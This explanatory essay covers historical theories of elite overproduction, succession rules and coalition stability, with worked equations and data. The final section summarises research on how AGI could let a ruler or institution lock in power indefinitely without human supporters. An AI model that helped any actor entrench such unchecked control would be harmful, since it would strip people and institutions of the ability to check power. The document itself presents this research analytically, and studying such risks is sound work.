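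Delays of this sort make a system swing back and forth. In *Does History Cycle?*, Turchin compares this to the relationship between mice and weasels. Weasels multiply when mice are plentiful, eat most of them, and then starve, so predicting when the mice will crash requires counting weasels rather than the years since the last crash. For this reason, he objects to a journalist who applied Ibn Khaldun to the Arab uprisings of 2011 by noting that the regimes were about three generations old. In Turchin's view, the journalist should have looked at the number of elites instead of the regimes' age.

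### The political stress index

Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, kept Goldstone's idea of a single index but changed the formulas. He writes the political stress index as Ψ, the Greek letter psi:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

MMP is mass mobilization potential, EMP is elite mobilization potential and SFD is state fiscal distress. The mass component is

MMP = (1/*w*) × (*N*urb/*N*) × *A*

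where *w* is the relative wage, meaning a worker's wage *W* divided by *g*, the country's economic output (GDP) per person. *N* is the population, *N*urb is the number of people living in towns, and *A* is the proportion of the population aged 20 to 29. Low wages, crowded towns and many young adults all raise it. The state component is

SFD = (*Y*/*G*) × *D*

where *Y* is the government's debt, *G* is GDP and *D* measures how far people distrust the government. The elite component is

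EMP = (1/*ε*) × *E*/(*sN*)

where *E* is the number of elites and *ε* is their average income divided by GDP per person. The letter *s* stands for the number of government employees per head of population, so *sN* is the number of government posts. The first factor represents competition for money and the second competition for office.

Only changes in Ψ over time are meaningful. Turchin assumes that its three components multiply, so Ψ can stay low even when there are far too many elites, if ordinary people are content or the state is solvent and trusted. Popular accounts of elite overproduction tend to miss this.

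Two more equations describe how the number of elites changes:

*E*′ = *rE* + *μN*

*μ* = *μ*0(*w*0/*w* − 1)

The prime means the rate of change per year. The first term is natural growth, with *r* the yearly surplus of births over deaths per person. The second is social mobility, with *μ* the net number of people who rise into the elite each year as a fraction of the population. The constant *w*0 is the relative wage at which as many people rise into the elite as fall out of it, so the elite gains members through mobility when *w* is below *w*0. The constant *μ*0 sets how strongly mobility responds to wages.

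If elites and commoners multiply at the same rate, births and deaths don't change the elite's share of the population, *e* = *E*/*N*. The share then changes only through mobility, so *e*′ = *μ*.

Elite income comes from whatever the workers do not get. If *L* people work for a wage *W*, the surplus is *G* − *WL*. Dividing it by the number of elites and then by GDP per person gives

*ε* = (1 − *λw*)/*e*

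where *λ* = *L*/*N* is the proportion of the population that works, usually about half. This leaves out the state's share of output, which Turchin thinks is reasonable for the nineteenth-century United States, where the state took only a few percent. It also takes for granted that the economy runs on human workers who earn wages.

Suppose *λ* = 0.5, *w* = 1 and *s* stays constant. Workers and elites each get half of all output. If elites are 1% of the population, *ε* = 0.5/0.01 = 50, so the average member of the elite gets fifty times GDP per person. If their share doubles to 2%, *ε* halves to 25 and there are twice as many elites for each government post, so EMP quadruples.

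The whole loop is easier to follow if it starts with a fall in wages. Take *μ*0 = 0.002 and *w*0 = 1, Turchin's values for the nineteenth century, and suppose that *w* falls from 1 to 0.8 and stays there. Then *μ* = 0.002 × (1/0.8 − 1) = 0.0005, which adds 0.05 percentage points to the elite's share each year.

| Time | Elite share *e* | Elite income *ε* | EMP (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before wages fall | 1% | 50 | 1 |
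| Just after | 1% | 60 | 0.8 |
| 4 years later | 1.2% | 50 | 1.2 |
| 20 years later | 2% | 30 | 3.3 |
| 40 years later | 3% | 20 | 7.5 |

Cheap labour at first makes elites richer and less quarrelsome, but trouble follows a decade or two later. If wages return to their old level after twenty years, the elite stops growing but does not shrink. Its surplus is smaller, so EMP rises further, from 3.3 to 4. Wages would have to rise above *w*0 and stay there to bring the elite back down to 1% of the population, which would take thirty years with *w* = 1.2. Timely reform may therefore do little to reduce conflict among elites for a generation.

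The equations leave out aspirants and counter-elites, though. *E* counts only people already in the elite, and the model assumes that as their number grows, so does the number who are frustrated. A society with a small elite and many disappointed law graduates would have a low EMP, even though it is the kind of society the theory is meant to identify as at risk of instability.

### The model's run for the United States before the Civil War

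Turchin tested the equations on the decades before the American Civil War of 1861–65. He looked at the North, where he thinks most of the pressure arose, and took his population figures from Massachusetts, Connecticut, New York and New Jersey.

The simulation starts in 1790 with a rural population of about a million, growing at 2.5% a year in a region with room for 3.5 million. As the land fills up, more and more of the surplus moves to the towns. Demand for labour in the towns grows at 3% a year. At first this is faster than the growth of the urban population, so relative wages rise. Around 1820 the flow of migrants becomes too large for the urban economy to absorb, and relative wages start to fall.

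In this run, elites begin as 1% of the urban population. Their share falls slightly in the 1830s because the towns are growing so quickly, but they multiply after 1840 as successful artisans become manufacturers. Their average income rises from about 1820 but starts to fall once there are too many of them. Turchin held the state component constant because the federal government had no financial crisis in those years, so Ψ is MMP × EMP.

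| Quantity | Model output or data | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rural and urban population | Both | Model is close to the data until 1880 |
| Relative wage | Both | Rises until about 1820, then falls |
| Elite share of urban population | Model output | 1% in 1790, 2% by 1860, 3% by 1870 |
| Average elite income | Model output | Flat until 1820, rises, then falls after 1840 |
| Proportion aged 20–29 | Data | Fed into MMP |
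| Federal employees per 1,000 people | Data | Grow from about 0.5 to over 1, fed into EMP |
| Political stress index | Model output, using the two data series above | Lowest in 1830, rises after 1840, soars in the 1850s |
| Deaths in political violence | Data | Rise before the war, after the index does |

Turchin concludes that the index gave early warning, first of riots and then of the war. The timing is striking, but it partly reflects how he set up the model. He set the limit for the rural population at 3.5 million because it levelled off there later in the century. He also chose a growth rate for labour demand low enough to produce the fall in wages he already knew about. He admits that, for this kind of reason, the match with the population data is not surprising.

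The elites are a bigger problem, because they drive the explosion in the 1850s and the run contains no count of them to compare with the curve. It shows that rivalry would have increased sharply before the war if Americans entered the elite in the way Turchin's equation describes, but it doesn't show that they did. The equations also leave out slavery, over which the two sides fought. Turchin would probably not be troubled by this, since he follows Goldstone in comparing revolutions to earthquakes, where pressure builds up slowly and a particular event sets it off. A surplus of elites might explain why many ambitious people were ready for a fight without explaining what they fought about.

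### How marriage and inheritance set the pace

The American model assumes that elites and commoners have families of the same size. This is reasonable for a monogamous society, but a man with several wives can have many more children, and if they all inherit his rank, the elite can grow without any commoners joining it. This practice, called polygyny, was common among the elites of the Islamic societies that Ibn Khaldun studied. Turchin uses it to explain why Ibn Khaldun's dynasties lasted only about a century, while the cycles Turchin finds in Christian Europe lasted two or three.

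One can add this to the equations by giving the two groups different growth rates. The elite share then changes at the rate (*r*E − *r*N)*e* + *μ*, where *r*E is the elite's natural growth rate and *r*N is everyone else's. If elites grow by 6% a year and commoners by 2%, the share doubles in about 17 years even when *μ* is zero. With wages constant, as in the first example above, EMP would quadruple in that time.

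A rough formula connects this growth to the length of a cycle. Turchin (2009), in *Long-Term Population Cycles in Human Societies*, borrows it from the mathematics of predators and prey:

*T* ≈ 2π/*r*

Here *T* is the length of the cycle in years and *r* is the annual growth rate. Growth of 2% to 3% a year, which is typical of human populations when nothing limits them, gives cycles of about 200 to 300 years. For a ruling family, suppose a generation is thirty years. If each man has two sons who grow up to have families of their own, the line grows by about 2.3% a year and the cycle lasts 270 years. If each has six, the line grows by 6% a year and the cycle lasts 105 years, which is surprisingly close to Ibn Khaldun's figure. The match is weak evidence, though, because Turchin offered the formula as a crude estimate for whole populations, and it assumes that decline is about as fast as growth.

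Ibn Khaldun said that a dynasty's rule lasts three or four generations because each one forgets more of what the founders knew. On Turchin's account, the number of generations depends on family size, so a dynasty whose men had only two sons each could last much longer, even in great luxury.

Turchin thinks Saudi Arabia is the present-day society closest to Ibn Khaldun's pattern. The descendants of its founder receive allowances, and the state must also spend enough on its other subjects to keep them content. Turchin expects the dynasty to fall when the allowances its princes expect add up to more than the oil revenue left after that spending. In *Scientific prediction in historical sociology*, Turchin, Grinin and colleagues (2006) modelled a version of this and forecast unmanageable debt within 5 to 20 years (by 2026 at the latest, counting from publication), with the collapse of the state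 soon afterwards. They allowed that oil prices could change the timing a great deal.

The number of aspirants depends on inheritance rules as well as births. If only the eldest son inherits his father's rank, the established elite stays the same size but his brothers become aspirants, although some may accept early on that they will not get the position.

The Mamluks, who ruled Egypt from 1250 to 1517, went further and barred their sons from the ruling elite, so its size depended on how many new slave soldiers they bought. Turchin credits this policy with making the regime so stable that it survived the Black Death and fell only to an Ottoman invasion. But limiting the size of the elite did not stop its members from fighting over the throne. Baybars, one of the early sultans, took power in 1260 after helping to murder his predecessor.

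### What went wrong in Poland

The most detailed mathematical criticism comes from two researchers who wanted to use the model. In *Political Stress Index of Poland* (2024, revised 2025), Stachowiak and Pasek applied Turchin's formulas to their own country. For recent decades they could count the elites, which Turchin had not done for the 1850s. Using Polish labour statistics, they included all managers, doctors, lawyers and professors, plus a tenth of some other professions such as journalism. The result was close to what a Polish sociologist had found by another method.

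The modelled elite share was very different from the counted one. With the constants Turchin used for the twentieth century, *μ*0 = 0.1 and *w*0 = 1, the modelled share fell from 10% in 1990 to 2% by 2020. When it was set equal to the counted share in 1998, it was below zero by 2020. When Stachowiak and Pasek ran the model from 1950, it put 93% of Poles in the elite in the 1990s. Moving the whole curve down to fit the present gave a negative share in the past.

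These results are possible because the equation *e*′ = *μ* does not limit the share to between 0 and 100%. If wages stay below *w*0, the share grows forever, and if they stay above it, the share eventually becomes negative.

The elite can grow even when wages average *w*0, because years of low wages add more to it than years of high wages remove. Suppose that *w*0 = 1 and that *w* is 0.8 in half of all years and 1.2 in the other half. Then *w*0/*w* − 1 is 0.25 in the low years and about −0.17 in the high ones. Even with the smaller constant of 0.002, an elite of 1% would nearly double in a century. For wages that swing smoothly around 1 by an amount *a*, Stachowiak and Pasek show that the elite share holds steady only if *w*0 is √(1 − *a*²). At any other value, it rises or falls without limit.

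The second fault is in EMP. The number of elites enters it twice, once in the ratio of elites to posts and again inside *ε*, because more elites means less income for each. Substituting one formula into the other gives

EMP = *e*²/(*s*(1 − *λw*))

which is why doubling the elite quadrupled EMP in the example above. Turchin did intend to measure two kinds of competition, so this is not simply a slip. But it makes the index depend heavily on the quantity that he had to simulate. If the model triples an elite that really only doubled, EMP will rise ninefold when it should have risen fourfold.

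Stachowiak and Pasek also complain that Turchin gives little reason for his choice of constants, and that he uses a *μ*0 of 0.002 for one century and 0.1 for the next. The difference between the two values may reflect a change of units. In the nineteenth-century run, *e* is a share of the urban population, while in the twentieth-century run Turchin plots it as an index whose pre-war average is 1. If that average stood for an elite of 2%, then 0.1 on the index would equal 0.002 of the population, and the two values would agree. Stachowiak and Pasek put 0.1 into a model of shares, which on this reading makes the elite swing about fifty times too widely. In one of their comparisons, the Polish elite quadruples between 1995 and 2020 with the larger constant and grows by about 3% with the smaller. The figure of 93% therefore probably exaggerates the fault, though the missing limits and the drift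 are real with either constant.

Their repair is to multiply the rate of change by *e*(1 − *e*):

*e*′ = *e*(1 − *e*) *μ*0(*w*0/*w* − 1)

As the share approaches 0 or 100%, the extra factor approaches zero and the change slows to a stop. They call this an ad hoc fix. It prevents impossible numbers, but a long run of low wages can still push the share close to 100%, which is far too large for an elite. It also makes the number of newcomers depend on how many elites there already are, so a society that started with none could never get any.

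Another objection, a social one, is that Turchin's mechanism requires badly paid people to be able to rise into the elite and to have no other way out of low wages. Poland did not fit this model either under communism or after it joined the European Union in 2004. Under communism the state owned industry, so a worker could not start a factory and would earn much the same in any other job. After 2004, many young Poles who were unhappy with their prospects emigrated.

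Even so, the index for 1950 onwards peaks around the time communism fell, which Stachowiak and Pasek think is too close a match to dismiss. They acknowledge that the index omits public distrust, for lack of reliable polls, and that it closely follows the national debt, which may therefore explain much of the match. The elite component also rises almost 200-fold while the mass component hardly changes, which would imply that ordinary Poles had almost no influence on events, a conclusion they find unacceptable. When they used the counted elites for recent decades, they found no sign of a coming upheaval, and the index fell slightly after 2010 while Polish politics became more polarized.

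Stachowiak and Pasek would keep the equation but give *e* a new meaning. Since it adds up every year in which wages fell short of *w*0, they suggest that it measures resentment, which builds up over a long time and does not disappear after one good year. Polish workers in the 1970s could grow more resentful even though they could not join the elite. They think the model still has some predictive power on this reading, but needs fundamental revision and more testing before it stops looking like a just-so story.

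If they are right, the part of the model that works is about ordinary people's anger over pay and no longer includes the surplus of elites. The claim about elites would then rest on Goldstone's original, simpler argument that people who expect high positions will fight when there are too few to go round. That argument doesn't need differential equations, but it also does not predict when the fighting will start.

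## The view that succession rules and organisation decide

A shortage of high positions leads to fighting only if the people who miss out think they have some chance of getting one. Where everyone expects everyone else to support the king's eldest son, even a very ambitious younger son sees no point in rebelling. Some political scientists and economists therefore doubt that the age of a ruling group or the number of its claimants matters much on its own. In their view, members will stay together if they know who takes over next and what everyone else gets.

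### The danger of naming an heir

If an old ruler names no heir, the ministers and generals who serve him for rewards know that the next ruler may stop the rewards or get rid of them as possible rivals. They begin preparing for a struggle over the throne while the old ruler is still alive, and one of them may strike before the others are ready. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, call this the coordination problem. Most of the elite would rather keep what they have than risk a struggle, but they can keep it only if they all settle on the same successor.

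Naming an heir solves this problem but creates another, which the political scientist John Herz called the crown-prince problem in 1952. The heir gains more than anyone else from the ruler's death, and he becomes more able to cause it as he gains supporters. The economist Gordon Tullock added in *Autocracy* (1987) that an heir who murders the ruler has "reasonable security that he will get away with it", presumably because, as the new ruler, he would decide whether to investigate.

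Li, Yu and Zhang (2015), in *Successor's Dillemma*, model this as a contest over a fixed body of supporters, in which an heir who wins over a share *θ* leaves the ruler with 1 − *θ*. An heir with a small *θ* will probably lose to his rivals once the ruler is dead, while one with a large *θ* could overthrow the ruler now, so the ruler has a reason to remove him first. In data on 169 long-serving dictators between 1875 and 2011, they find support for the model's predictions that dictators name a successor only when they are able to remove him, and that successors who build up their own power aggressively are less likely to take office. Mao Zedong brought down two of his chosen successors, Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao. Juan Carlos, whom the Spanish dictator Franco named in 1969, waited quietly until Franco died six years later and then turned Spain into a democracy.

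Kai Konrad and Vai-Lam Mui use a game-theoretic model in *The Prince--or Better No Prince?* to show that a named heir threatens the ruler but can also protect him from other challengers, who would have to overcome the heir as well. Whether naming an heir is worth the risk depends on who the heir is, and Tullock thought the ruler's eldest son was usually the best choice.

### Eldest sons, brothers and elections

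Tullock's argument for primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, is mostly about age. A son of twenty whose father is forty-five can expect a long reign even if he waits for his father to die. The king's brother may be only two years younger than the king and could easily die before him. The elite also gain from a young heir, since he will probably live to reward them for decades.

Medieval Europe is a good test because its monarchies were alike in many ways but handed on power differently. A king's death was often dangerous for everyone, and OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) recounts the civil wars and foreign invasions that followed. Kokkonen and Sundell collected data on 961 monarchs in 42 states between 1000 and 1800 and sorted them by succession rule. Under agnatic seniority, common among the Slavic states, the throne passed from brother to brother before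 reaching the next generation. Under election, leading nobles chose the king, usually from the royal family. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a monarch as deposed if people within the country murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

| | Primogeniture | Election | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
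| Average age on taking the throne | 26 | 30 | 35 |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22 years | 15 years | 10 years |
| Share with a son as successor | 56% | 25% | 22% |

Dividing the share of rulers deposed by the average length of reign gives roughly 0.7 depositions per hundred years of rule under primogeniture, 4 under election and 6 under seniority.

Kokkonen and Sundell estimated the hazard of deposition, the rate at which reigning monarchs were deposed. They allowed for time trends, since monarchs may also have become safer over time for other reasons. The hazard was 75% lower under primogeniture than under election, and still 63% lower after they also controlled for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. The age of the state made no detectable difference, but they did not control for the age of the ruling family, so the results are of little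 help in judging whether Ibn Khaldun was right.

Kings who were already secure may have been the ones who managed to introduce primogeniture. To check this, Kokkonen and Sundell compared periods within the same state, relying on the twelve states that changed their succession rule. The hazard was still about two-thirds lower in the periods with primogeniture. Parliaments had seemed to halve the hazard in comparisons between states, but they made no clear difference within a state. Comparisons within a state do not rule out the possibility that kings changed the law when they were unusually strong.

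Their coding may also favour primogeniture a little. They counted a new succession law only if someone took the throne under it and reigned for at least a year. If a king proclaimed primogeniture and his son lost the crown within six months, the failure would not count against primogeniture. The same test applied to the other rules, but primogeniture was the one that spread.

The evidence that age gaps are the reason is weaker. Monarchs whose brothers succeeded them were about four times as likely to lose the throne as monarchs whose sons did. But a usurper who overthrows a king seldom gives the crown to the king's son, so the deposition may be the reason a son did not succeed, rather than a result of having a brother as heir. Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge this problem. Still, seniority did worse than election, even though only seniority made clear who would rule next. They conclude that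 a ruler is safer with no clear heir than with one of about his own age.

This weakens the idea that any clear succession rule is enough. It also matters for groups that appoint their successors, since a capable deputy is often about as old as the leader.

Nobles had reasons to accept election and seniority, even though these rules were more dangerous. They usually produced adult kings who could lead an army, while primogeniture sometimes produced a child king or an incompetent one. States with primogeniture lost more monarchs to foreign enemies in the eleventh and twelfth centuries, but they lost fewer later and survived better in the long run. Of the 19 states that had primogeniture throughout, ten were still independent in 1800, and only one of the other nine, Mallorca, fell to conquest. None of the 11 states that kept to election or seniority survived. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and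 Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, by the same researchers and a co-author, describes their later book, which reports that primogeniture also went with fewer civil wars at the moment of succession.

Krishnarajan, Moller and Sundell argue from data on 27 European monarchies that sons, daughters, brothers and sisters strengthened a ruling house against its nobles and foreign powers. A relative could claim the throne, but could also serve as a general or marry an ally, so we could not work out how many rivals a king had just by counting his relatives.

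### How the Ottomans stopped killing their brothers

Under the early Ottoman sultans, every son had a claim to the throne, and there was no rule for choosing between them. According to Dominic Ricottone's wiki, a prince left for a provincial post at twelve, and when the sultan died, the first to get back to Istanbul took the throne. The winner usually had his brothers killed; Mehmed III, who became sultan in 1595, killed nineteen. This left no brothers to rebel, but it also meant that even a prince with little wish to rule had to fight for the throne or expect to be killed.

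The killing mostly stopped in the seventeenth century. Ahmed I, Mehmed's successor, let his brother Mustafa live, and Mustafa took the throne when Ahmed died in 1617. From then on the eldest male of the dynasty usually inherited, while the court kept the other princes confined to the palace. Princes who had never governed a province or commanded soldiers could hardly raise an army, and wars between brothers ended.

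Soldiers and officials still deposed sultans, in 1622, 1648, 1687, 1703 and 1730, and each time they chose a replacement from the relatives in the palace. Seniority also had a poor record in Europe, but for a different reason. The Ottoman heirs were too weak to overthrow a sultan themselves, but their presence made it easy for others to do so. The Ottoman family kept the throne until 1922, so the new succession rule did prevent the heirs from destroying the dynasty, but it gave soldiers and officials more say over which heir ruled.

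### Sharing out the ministries in the Gulf

An heir who is passed over for the throne may accept a senior post instead, such as the interior ministry. The political scientist Michael Herb, in *All in the Family* (1999), used this idea to explain why the ruling families of the Persian Gulf survived when the kings of Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Iran fell. In what he calls a dynastic monarchy, the family as a whole controls the state. Its members run the important ministries and command the armed forces, so officers from outside the family find it hard to stage a coup. Family members also choose the ruler from among themselves and can remove him.

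These families quarrel a lot, but Herb expects the quarrels to stop short of civil war. In a summary of the argument by AGSI (2017), a research institute on the Gulf, relatives eventually join the strongest contender because the whole family could lose the monarchy in a long fight. The winner then compensates the losers with money and offices. On this account, a large family is an advantage because it provides more loyal people to put in charge. By contrast, the Ming emperors of China paid their relatives but kept them out of office.

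The Carnegie Endowment (2017), a think tank, points out that only one of the Arabian peninsula's monarchies, Yemen's, has disappeared, although individual monarchs have often been in trouble with their families. Herb's theory explains both facts. Qatar had four emirs after independence in 1971, and relatives overthrew two of them. The Saudi family deposed one king, and a nephew assassinated another. Kokkonen and Sundell found that families in six Middle Eastern monarchies without primogeniture had deposed or murdered 11 of their 33 rulers since the early twentieth century, compared with none of the 11 rulers in Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco, which have primogeniture. Nine countries are too few to prove much. But a family that can replace a bad king without a war is doing quite well if the aim is to keep the family in power rather than any particular ruler.

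Saudi Arabia had the largest of these arrangements, and the breakdown of that arrangement is the best test of the theory. The kingdom's founder, Ibn Saud, had more than forty sons. *A Fourth Saudi State* (Steinberg, 2026) describes how the throne passed from one son to another after his death in 1953, as long as the leading princes accepted the next king. From 1975, a dozen or more princes made the main decisions by consensus. Different branches of the family controlled the regular army, the interior ministry's forces and the National Guard, so a prince trying to seize power would have had to face the others.

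The brothers grew old together. Abdallah became king in 2005 at about 80, and two crown princes died within a year of each other, in 2011 and 2012. Salman, who took the throne in 2015, was 79. He removed his half-brother Muqrin as crown prince, replaced him with a nephew, Muhammad bin Naif, and made his own son, Muhammad bin Salman, second in line.

In June 2017, bin Salman's men reportedly held bin Naif overnight without his medicine until he agreed to resign. That November, bin Salman removed Prince Mitab, who commanded the National Guard, and detained a dozen or so princes and about 200 businessmen and officials in a Riyadh hotel. He now controlled every armed force in the country. In 2020 he had bin Naif and one of the king's brothers arrested. Steinberg compares the 2017 removals to a coup and judges that, as of late 2025, nobody in the kingdom could threaten bin Salman's rule.

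As Herb's theory predicted, most of the family fell in line behind the strongest contender, there was no civil war, and the Al Saud still rule. But contrary to the theory, the ministries did not protect the princes who held them, and bin Salman took control of them all in under three years. The losers were not compensated either, and many had to hand over money, about $100 billion in total by bin Salman's account. This looks more like the second stage of Ibn Khaldun's scheme, when the ruler shuts out his relatives, though it came two generations after the founder, rather later than Ibn Khaldun would have expected.

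Commentators disagree about the cause. *Saudi Arabia's populist temptation*, a 2017 opinion article in The Japan Times, argues that the family had grown so large and divided that keeping it united was no longer worth the cost. Shihabi's *The Saudi Succession and the Sociocultural-Religious Reforms of Mohammed bin Salman*, which is sympathetic to the crown prince, blames the founder for leaving no system that could protect the kingdom from struggles among his heirs.

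The timing favours the second explanation. The family was already very large in the decades when it shared power. In the 2010s, however, it was running out of brothers to take the throne, and the custom of passing it to the next brother did not determine which brother's son should follow. The family's size did make that question harder to settle. Once the throne began to pass from father to son, one branch would keep it and all the others would lose their chance for good, so there was much more to fight over than when every brother could hope for a turn.

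### How fear can hold a committee together

In a ruling committee without a king, any majority could expel the others and divide what they had. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, argues that this does not always end with one person in charge because members know that if they help expel a colleague, they may be next.

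In the model, each member has a fixed amount of power, and any set of members with more than half of the group's total power can expel the others. Expelled members lose their power for good. Those who remain divide the benefits of office in proportion to their power, so each wants the group to be as small as possible while still belonging to it. Nobody can make a binding promise to stop after the first expulsion. Suppose that the members are almost equally powerful but that no two sets of them have exactly the same total power.

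- **One member.** There is nobody to expel, so the group is stable.
- **Two members.** One is slightly stronger and therefore has more than half of the power. He expels the other.
- **Three members.** Any two could expel the third. But they would then be a group of two, and the weaker of them would go next. She can see this coming and refuses to take part. No member has a majority alone, so all three stay.
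- **Four to six members.** Three members can always be found who have more than half of the power. (With six, if one set of three has slightly less than half, the other three have slightly more.) Since a group of three is stable, those three can expel the rest without fear.
- **Seven members.** Three are no longer enough. A plot needs at least four members, but a group of four, five or six would shrink to three, so some of the plotters would be voting for their own removal. They refuse, and the rest are too few to act. All seven stay.

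By the same reasoning, seven members of a group of eight to fourteen can form a majority and are safe from one another afterwards, so a committee of twelve would shrink to seven. The next stable size is fifteen. This agrees with the 2008 paper's general result that when power is nearly equal and a simple majority decides, the stable sizes are 2*ᵐ* − 1 for whole numbers *m*, or 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

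The committee of twelve expels its five strongest members. Every member wants a larger share of the total, and shares are larger when colleagues are weaker, so the seven weakest members prefer to ally with each other. Being slightly more powerful than everyone else is a disadvantage here, unless a member is powerful enough to win alone.

Deaths and appointments are also dangerous in the model. If one of seven members dies and nobody fills the seat, the remaining six will shrink to three. If the seven admit an eighth, such as a member's daughter, one of the eight will have to go. A committee could avoid both dangers by agreeing to fill each vacancy at once and never add a seat, which is a much narrower requirement than a general agreement to get along. Each newcomer would have to be about as powerful as the person who left.

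The exact numbers depend on small details and should not be taken literally. If each member has exactly one vote, neither person in a group of two has the majority needed to expel the other, so the group is stable. Two members of a group of three can therefore safely expel the third. The stable sizes become 1, 2, 4 and 8, and a different voting threshold changes them again.

| Members at the start | Left when power is nearly equal and over half decides | Left when votes are exactly equal and over half decides | Left when power is nearly equal and over two-thirds decides |
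|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 12 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| 15 | 15 | 8 | 11 |

A two-thirds rule would save four of the five people whom a simple majority would expel from the committee of twelve. But making it harder to expel people can also lead to more expulsions. The same rule would make a group of three less safe, because two members who cannot expel each other have no reason to keep the third.

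Some of the assumptions matter more than the arithmetic. Real politicians don't know exactly how powerful their colleagues are and can misjudge what those colleagues will do next. Expelled members may keep their friends in the army and come back. Expulsion may also do more harm than good, in which case even an unstable group could last for years.

The model's largest omission is trust. Two of the three sisters who founded the bakery chain could safely expel the third if each were certain that the other would never turn on her. In the model, distrust protects all three. Solidarity within part of a group makes it easier for that part to get rid of the rest, although Ibn Khaldun thought that solidarity held a ruling group together. Members who trust everyone equally, as founders sometimes do, would have no such faction. Their successors might trust only a few colleagues, which in this model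 is more dangerous than trusting nobody.

### Who keeps the rules

One objection to this view is that rulers powerful enough to break a succession rule will keep it only while they gain from it. A group that has stayed united under a good rule may have done so only because its members were too evenly matched to break it, in which case the rule reflected the balance of power and did not itself cause the peace.

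The Saudi case supports this reply. When King Salman made his son Mohammed bin Salman crown prince, he also amended the kingdom's Basic Law to bar future kings from doing the same. The ban may have reassured the other branches of the family, but the next king can reverse it by decree, according to a second analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2017).

Party rules have had similar trouble. Li and colleagues, writing in 2015, called a party with term and age limits the only realistic solution to the successor's dilemma, and gave Mexico's long-ruling party and China since 1992 as their examples. Three years later China abolished the term limit on its presidency. (How revolutionary parties fare after their founders die is a separate question.)

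Primogeniture lasted for centuries in much of Europe, even though kings often had personal reasons to prefer a younger son or a brother, and many nobles would have liked a weaker heir. It probably lasted partly because it worked as a convention. If a noble expects all the others to support the eldest son, he does the same, because supporting anyone else is likely to get him killed. The rule can therefore survive without outside enforcement, even if each noble would privately have chosen someone else.

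Appointment never gained the same force in Europe, perhaps because a king could change his mind about his chosen heir. A rule that allows less discretion leaves less room for disagreement. Kokkonen and Sundell trace the Norman invasion of England in 1066 to doubts about whom the old king had chosen.

Powerful people can also have a reason to create rules that limit their own power. The economist Roger Myerson argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) that a contender for power needs supporters, who will fight for him only if they believe he will reward them afterwards. Once he has won, he could cheat any one of them and keep the support of the rest. He can make his promise believable by giving his supporters a council or court where they meet, learn how he has treated each of them, and can bring him down together if he cheats. He accepts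 this limit because he would find it hard to recruit anyone without it.

This gives the rules a firmer basis than good intentions, but they still depend on self-interest. The council restrains the ruler because he will need its members' help again, against a rival or an invader. In their research survey *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) still list palace coups and the breakdown of the ruler's own coalition among the main threats to a dictator. A ruler who no longer needed supporters, perhaps because he commanded an obedient superintelligence, would have no reason to fear their council or keep it.

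## The view that superintelligence would end the cycle

No ruler has yet been able to do without supporters, and some researchers think the old pattern of rise and decline would end with one who could. They argue that governments have broken up largely because rulers could not live forever, decide what their successors would want, or run a state without helpers who had plans of their own. Advanced AI might remove these limits.

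*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) presents the fullest version of the case. It defines a feature of the world as locked in from some date if a very well-informed observer would have been uncertain about the feature's long-run future before that date and much less uncertain afterwards. A feature can be locked in even if someone is able to change it, as long as they almost certainly won't.

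Their main claim is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do all the relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Such an institution would not need superintelligence, but most of the world's economic and military powers would first have to agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. They argue that this is feasible, and say little about whether anyone would want to do it. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth and is willing to give up economic growth and new technology.

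### Death and the succession problem

The economist Bryan Caplan earlier raised a similar concern in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), which asks whether totalitarian states were short-lived by nature or only by luck. In *What the Future Holds*, a blog post about the chapter, he writes that for such states "succession is the key to longevity". The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China became less repressive after Mao. A regime could try to raise more reliable successors by shielding them from foreign ideas, but as long as freer countries exist, it would fall dangerously behind them. Caplan therefore feared technology that solves the succession problem and movement toward a world government. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists longer lives for leaders among the technologies he had in mind, along with better surveillance and ways of engineering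 citizens' behaviour.

The problem Caplan describes is a successor changing course, which is different from a ruling group splitting. Khrushchev denounced Stalin, but the same party kept ruling. A group can also agree completely about policy and still fight over who carries it out.

AGI might speed up medicine enough to stop people ageing, and AI systems would not age. It is less clear how much longer this would keep a ruler in power. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing the average dictator would last only four years longer. Most dictators lose power to the people around them well before old age becomes a problem.

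Long-serving rulers matter most here, and they differ from the average. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) covers 181 leaders of non-monarchical authoritarian regimes who were in power at some point between 1992 and 2019. Among those who had ruled for twenty years or more, death in office was the most common exit, at 31%, while revolts removed 24% and coups 10%. Among long-serving leaders aged 65 or over who had concentrated power in their own hands, half died in office. If the other risks stay constant from year to year, abolishing natural death would roughly double the remaining time in power of leaders in this older group, and would lengthen it by about 45% for long-serving leaders as a whole.

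The average age of dictators has already risen from 55 in 1950 to 65, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55, according to Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo. This may be because medicine has improved or because dictators have become better at staying in power.

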